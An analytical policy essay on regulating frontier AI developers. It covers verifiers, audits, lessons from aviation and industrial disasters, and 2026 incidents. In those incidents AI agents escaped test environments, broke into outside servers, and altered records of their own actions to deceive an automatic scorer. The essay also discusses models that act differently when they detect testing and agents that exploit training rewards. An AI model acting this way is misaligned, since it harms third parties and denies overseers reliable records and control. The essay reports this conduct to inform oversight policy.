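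Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test conversations and sees no dangerous answer. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so the developer cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 300,000 dangerous answers a day. This uncertainty would remain even if an auditor confirmed that the developer ran every test exactly as its framework required. It would be greater if real users asked different questions from the testers, or if the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

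Evidence about a developer's conduct is still useful. A company that skips its own tests has little basis for saying its model is safe, and a regulator can discover skipped tests without knowing how to measure a model's dangers. But if a law requires only this evidence, a developer can comply fully while nobody knows how dangerous its model is. This is a reason to require incident reports, as most of these laws and bills do, since the reports at least record what models have done.

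### Private verifiers

FRONTIER and MONITOR would both rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to check developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes and developers must buy oversight from one of several competing private regulators. Dean Ball, the co-author of the entity-based proposal, has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and a nonprofit called Fathom turned it into model legislation.

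In Ball's version, the government would put few restrictions on how the verifiers did their work and would supervise them mainly by reviewing their licences, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a summary of his proposal. He meant this as a temporary arrangement, to be replaced when people knew more about the risks.

Supporters argue that private verifiers will understand frontier models better than an agency could and will update their methods faster. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, quoted by Capitol Releases, thinks writing perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work, and wants competing verifiers who answer for real-world results. The claim is plausible, since agencies often struggle to hire technical staff. But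 competition will improve the checking only if verifiers compete on accuracy, and their customers may prefer lenient ones.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that under the main proposals developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. This conflict of interest is worse because verifiers would have few potential customers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so a verifier might have only two clients of similar size and would lose half its income if one left. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would first have to notice the leniency, which requires some of the expertise that verifiers are supposed to supply.

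The essay's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to assess them properly. This is an advantage over an auditor who is paid the same whether or not the model causes harm. Insurance works less well for the worst disasters. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the difference. Insurers also usually base prices on past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes.

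A less radical remedy would keep the verifiers but stop developers from choosing them. A regulator could assign a verifier to each developer and pay the verifier from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. The government could also do the checking itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few labs, this could be faster than building a private verification industry from scratch, and the checks could be more independent. The SAFE draft proposes government evaluators similar to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

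Supporters and critics do not always have the same kind of check in mind. Under the July FRONTIER bill, CAISI and other agencies would define acceptable risk, and verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes this verification as a "crash test" of the product, not an audit of whether a company kept its word. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring, which sounds more like an audit of management. A verifier could do both, but a crash test would produce evidence about the model, while a governance review mostly would not.

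States have moved cautiously. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body, but it failed in 2026. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. Connecticut has gone furthest, enacting a law in spring 2026 that creates a multiyear pilot. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't give it complete immunity.

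The Connecticut pilot should show whether private bodies can develop useful tests and whether companies will pay for them. It will be less informative about compulsory verification, because the companies that volunteer will probably be those that expect to pass.

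## Whether the lessons carry over to AI

People who want outside checks on AI developers often point to aviation, but they disagree about how much it relies on manufacturers to certify themselves. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that if Boeing found a structural problem in testing, it would not decide alone whether the aircraft was ready to fly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) claims that aviation "rejects manufacturer self-attestation". By contrast, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes self-certification as a central cause of the 737 MAX crashes and the default way of governing frontier AI today.

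Both descriptions are partly right. The FAA had to approve the MAX, but there is no evidence that anyone told it about the simulator test in which Boeing's pilot responded too slowly to MCAS, so in practice Boeing alone decided what to do about the result.

The pessimistic comparison between these disasters and AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The regimes behind the disasters relied on firms' internal processes.
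2. That reliance contributed to the harm.
3. Rules for frontier AI rely on developers' internal processes in the same way.
4. So the rules for frontier AI are likely to fail similarly.

### What the disasters establish

Every regulator of a complicated industry relies on what firms tell it, so all the regimes relied on firms' internal processes in a loose sense, but fewer of them used management-based regulation.

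| Case | Did the rules rely on the firm's own process? | Did that contribute to the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Yes, for the hazard analysis, but the FAA wrote the design standards | Yes, because nobody outside Boeing reassessed MCAS after the redesign |
| Deepwater Horizon | No rule required a management system, though the regulator encouraged one | Partly, but the regulator's own detailed rules also left out the most important test |
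| Lac-Mégantic | Yes, by law | Yes, but inspectors also failed to enforce a specific rule on brakes |
| Nimrod | Yes, by military regulation | Yes, because the safety case gave false assurance |
| German banks | Yes, for estimates of risk | Yes, in that capital requirements were too low, though no disaster followed from this alone |

Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* treats the FAA's delegation of certification work as a key part of the MAX crisis, but it is unclear how much difference keeping that work inside the FAA would have made. The German evidence is clearer, because banks' estimates were lower where a low estimate saved them capital. In all five cases, no outsider effectively compared the firm's analysis with what was happening in the aircraft, the well, the rail yard or the loan book. This supports the narrower premise that unchecked reliance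 on firms' own analysis contributed to the harm.

The cases also cannot show how often such regimes fail, since people study them because something went wrong. Suppose 95% of hazardous operations work under rules that rely partly on internal processes. About 95% of disasters would then happen under such rules even if this reliance had no effect on safety. Barkett and colleagues, who also examine the *Challenger* space shuttle and Three Mile Island, acknowledge that their cases show how organisations drift towards failure, not how often that drift ends in disaster.

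*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, opens with the MAX crashes but notes that such incidents are rare in aerospace, which it attributes to audits of how the parts of a system work together. The MAX crashes fit this explanation poorly, because the danger came from how a sensor, the MCAS software and the pilots interacted, and certification missed it. Still, anyone who argues that regimes like aviation's are likely to fail has to explain why airliners seldom crash.

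### Whether AI rules rely on developers in the same way

The AI laws now in force rely on developers more heavily than the FAA relied on Boeing for the 737 MAX. The FAA had its own design standards and had to approve the aircraft, whereas neither California nor the EU requires approval or a routine outside check of a frontier model. The federal proposals that would add government evaluators or a licence would rely on developers less than the FAA relied on Boeing, at least if the government could find the staff.

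As in the earlier cases, whether the regulation of management failed or was missing depends partly on the state of the law. California's duty to follow a published safety framework had been in force for six months when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Fortune (2026) cited AI safety experts who said the models may have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a temporary pause in development.

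If the experts are right, OpenAI broke a commitment it had already made, so the case would resemble Lac-Mégantic more than Deepwater Horizon. But they could say only that the models may have crossed a threshold. A regulator would have to prove that they did, which is difficult if a framework's thresholds are open to dispute.

### The break-ins of 2026

While OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, AI agents (models set up to act on their own) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI did not notice the breach for a week.

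Other developers then searched their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had accessed outside organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, from January, that had gone unnoticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also disclosed an incident, in which an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

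These incidents did far less harm than a plane crash or an oil spill. They are closer to the near misses that the National Academies wanted offshore regulators to collect. Both are useful because they show how companies handle warnings before a disaster.

These incidents also show how easily an auditor could miss such events. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. An auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Auditing a sample, as offshore auditors do with platforms, would rarely catch such events, so an auditor would need software that could search all the records.

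Several governments are investigating. CyberScoop reports that 15 US state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its questions on December 6. The Commission could open formal investigations before the end of December and impose fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

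It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which first reported the European inquiry, raised the question. Lawyers disagree about the answer, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the duties to report serious incidents and secure a model begin when a developer puts the model on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model it had never released, but the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale.

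OSHA's process safety rule applies both to plants that make chemicals for their own use and to plants that sell them, and either kind can explode. AI models can likewise do harm before they are released, and a law that covers only released models leaves out that period.

So far the public account comes mainly from the companies involved and from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, that OpenAI asked to investigate. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave the two groups transcripts from about 1,300 agents but asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period excluded warnings from May and June. OpenAI disclosed those warnings in its own report, but a company that wanted to hide something could set the same kind of limit. Barkett and colleagues suggest a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates independently of the industry and its regulator and publishes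 its findings in full.

### Likenesses

Boeing stood to lose up to $400 million if pilots needed simulator training, and AI developers also face commercial pressure because they are racing each other to release models. A week after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* excerpts a press report in which people said OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods to compete with Anthropic. Some of them said it had received warnings that this could lead to a hacking incident.

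The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* draws a parallel between Boeing and AI developers, arguing that looming deadlines tempt well-meaning executives to take shortcuts that become habits. There is strong evidence that AI developers are under pressure, but the evidence that pressure caused these incidents is weaker and comes largely from anonymous sources. By late August, OpenAI had paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra, though only after the break-in had become public.

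Barkett and colleagues propose using the public revisions to developers' safety frameworks to tell whether a developer is learning or drifting. If a company is learning, its changes should follow new safety information, whereas drift should show up as rules that loosen after competitors' releases. They leave this test to future research. They also concede that AI developers are much more aware of such risks than Boeing or NASA was, but doubt that awareness is enough.

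**Warnings that stay inside the company.** In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began 11 days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

This resembles how Boeing handled its own representative's concerns about MCAS in 2016, in that the firm had information the regulator did not. But the staff at OpenAI saw the warning and misjudged its importance, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse apparently did with the acid on the reactor. A duty to stop a test and notify a regulator whenever a model leaves its test environment might have helped, but protection for whistleblowers would not have, because nobody had silenced the staff.

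Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the hacking only because the companies chose to disclose it. This is true of Anthropic's incidents, which nobody detected when they happened, but less accurate for OpenAI's. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. When an internal test goes wrong without reaching anyone else, there is no outside victim who might notice it.

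**A regulator with less expertise than the firm.** Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to judge frontier models mostly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind every year. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. METR and Redwood produced a 91-page analysis of the attack within weeks of the disclosure, and the UK AI Security Institute could run its own hacking tests, although one went wrong. Freedman and Hadfield also think that the expertise exists, but that no system requires anyone to use it.

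The 737 MAX case supports their view. The FAA had engineers who would probably have spotted the danger of MCAS if anyone had shown them the full design. A regulator without access will look ignorant however good its staff are, and AI regulators have even less access than the FAA did.

**Changes after the safety analysis.** Boeing made MCAS more powerful without redoing its safety assessment. AI developers change their products much more often. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) notes that within a year ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images. In 2023 outsiders also built AutoGPT, a program that made existing text models carry out plans with many steps. No developer's audit had tested for the dangers of this use, because it did not exist when the auditors did their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler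 and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that they lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true.

Boeing's managers decided to expand MCAS, so a rule could require a new assessment whenever managers approve a change. But an AI model can develop dangerous behavior without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. A duty to reassess AI models therefore has to apply at set intervals or when measurements change, as well as after deliberate changes.

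AI companies have already ignored warnings, as companies in other safety-critical industries did. It is reasonable to predict that they will also rely on outdated safety analyses, though none of the 2026 incidents is a clear case of this.

### Differences

Aviation has mature engineering standards, so a reviewer could compare MCAS with the accepted scale of hazard classes and show where Boeing's reasoning went wrong. Frontier AI has no such scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists areas where AI does not fit established risk management frameworks, and others where developers fall short of practices that experts apparently agree on.

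AI has no long accident record. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It proposes a government database of incidents modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system.

These gaps are a reason to expect less from management duties in AI than in aviation, because an inspector has little to compare a developer's analysis with. They don't favour licensing, because an agency also needs a standard for deciding whether to grant a licence. Simple rules about conduct are least affected, because an inspector can check whether a model's test environment is connected to the internet without a theory of how dangerous the model is.

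There are few frontier developers, which weakens the argument from variety but also makes direct checking more practical. A government could more easily afford to put evaluators inside five companies than inspectors in 25,000 chemical facilities. But the technology still changes quickly, and Manheim and colleagues think standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Together, these two facts favour a regulator with its own staff at each company and the power to update its rules quickly.

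A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but in one of its incidents, according to CRN, the model concluded that the machine it had broken into was real and stopped its attack. This was reassuring, but a model could also behave well in tests and badly in use.

In the earlier example, 1,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer could rule out only rates above about 0.3%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 100 conversations are informative. A model with a true rate of 3%, ten times higher, would then still have about a 5% chance of passing, and the results would not reveal this. If the model recognised every test, the results would provide no evidence of how it behaves in use.

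Test results can depend on the setting even without deception. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A regulator would therefore need to know how closely a test's setting matched real use.

An AI model, unlike an aircraft sensor, can recognise an artificial task and respond to being tested. People also respond to being tested, which is why inspectors value surprise visits, but a surprise visit does not stop a model from recognising the test. This counts against any rule that depends on tests before release, whether the developer, a private verifier or a licensing agency runs them. It favours monitoring models in use and restricting what they can access.

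The OpenAI agents also tampered with records of their own actions. METR and Redwood told Forlini that most of the agents' effort went into convincing an automatic scorer that they had obtained their answers legitimately. Management-based regulation depends heavily on records. MMA's supervisors overlooked useful data from their locomotives, but that data was unaltered. AI developers will need records that their models cannot alter, and auditors will have to verify this.

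Finally, some AI harms might be irreversible. Every industry discussed so far improved its rules by learning from disasters. After the second MAX crash, regulators grounded the plane, investigators worked out what had happened, and Boeing repaired the fleet. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that even a catastrophic bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, while leading AI developers discuss human extinction. Barkett and colleagues add that a large AI failure might also be too hard to understand for anyone to learn from it.

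A low annual risk is much less reassuring when the disaster would be unrecoverable. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 26% over 30 years, and later reforms could not undo the disaster. This is the best reason to demand more of AI developers than of other firms, including approval before they build or use certain models. Its strength depends on how likely such a disaster is. Collman and colleagues acknowledge heavy disagreement about this, and we can't resolve it by looking at the record of planes, trains and oil wells.

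### Three different conclusions

The cases do not support the popular conclusion that firms should not check themselves, at least if it is taken literally. The FAA had far too few engineers to check whole airliners without the manufacturer, and government inspectors also missed the loose door plug on the MAX and the acid at Davis-Besse. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws eight lessons for AI from voluntary safety measures in aviation and nuclear power. Those measures suggest that a firm's own checks are worth having, but they are poor evidence for self-regulation by itself because they operated alongside regulators that could ground an aircraft or close a plant.

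The cases do support the view that a firm should not be the *only* one checking its own safety. People who say that companies should not "grade their own homework" often mean this. Brundage and colleagues, who also use the slogan, want outside auditors to examine a developer's security, its decision-making and the models it uses internally, as well as the ones it sells. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also draws on other high-risk industries and proposes that developers document their safety practices throughout development and disclose them to an independent auditor.

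A second conclusion, and the one the cases support best, is that duties to manage risk need to be backed by independent testing and hard limits. Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once plants no longer chose them and engineers repeated some of their readings. The output floor limits what a bank can gain from an optimistic model. The FAA's conditions for the MAX's return made a wrong assumption about pilots' reactions much less dangerous.

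This is harder to apply to AI because both parts need something measurable to work on. Independent testing is improving, but Brundage and colleagues do not think auditors can yet get enough access and certainty to rule out serious deception by a developer. They divide audits into four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and consider the top two infeasible for now.

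The limits could start with a rule on conduct that requires developers to cut every connection between hacking tests and the internet, keep records out of the models' reach and stop a test as soon as a model escapes. Several of the 2026 incidents began with connections that should not have existed, so this rule addresses a known danger. It would need exceptions, because a total ban on connections would prevent some tests that governments want to run. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had deliberately given its model internet access. The rule would also do little about the risks of models already released.

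The disasters are weak evidence for the third conclusion, that licensing or bans should replace management duties, because several of them happened under something like a licence. The FAA certified the MAX, the Minerals Management Service approved BP's well, and bank supervisors approved the German models, and each relied on the firm's own analysis. Licensing gives a regulator the power to refuse, which California lacks, but not the knowledge to use that power well. An agency would probably still require developers to analyse their own risks, and would base its decision partly on the results.

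Narrow bans have a better record. Canada prohibited one-person crews on trains carrying dangerous goods, and regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX until Boeing had repaired it. Neither ban replaced the firm's duty to manage its risks. None of these industries offers a case comparable to a ban on developing more powerful AI models. The argument for such a ban could still be correct, but it has to rest on how bad and irreversible the harm could be.

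### When conduct is all a rule can reach

Supporters of management duties have a good reply to the whole comparison, which is that the developer's conduct may be the only thing a rule can govern if there is no agreed test of whether a model is safe. Without such a test, a regulator cannot enforce a limit on danger, and a licensing agency has no sound basis for granting or refusing a licence.

Manheim and colleagues make a version of this argument under the heading "Audit the process, not just the product". They compare AI with drugs and nuclear power, where inspectors cannot judge safety from the finished product alone. Someone can tamper with a model's training data without leaving a visible trace in the model, so an auditor has to look at how the developer collected the data. They also warn that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", and they want a permanent board to keep audit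 standards up to date.

The 2026 incidents strengthen the reply. OpenAI let a test continue after an alert, and Anthropic's models had internet access because of a configuration error. These were management failures that a regulator with access to the right records could have identified without a complete measure of the models' dangers. Better management would have been the most direct way to prevent them.

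Good conduct by a developer doesn't guarantee a safe model. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can comply fully with every safety process and still have a catastrophe, because people come to treat warning signs as normal while following the rules.

The reply therefore shows that conduct is worth regulating even if developers cannot yet prove that their models are safe, but not that a developer who has behaved well should be free to release a model. When a developer follows its plan, the regulator learns that the developer was careful but must still decide how much unmeasured risk to accept.
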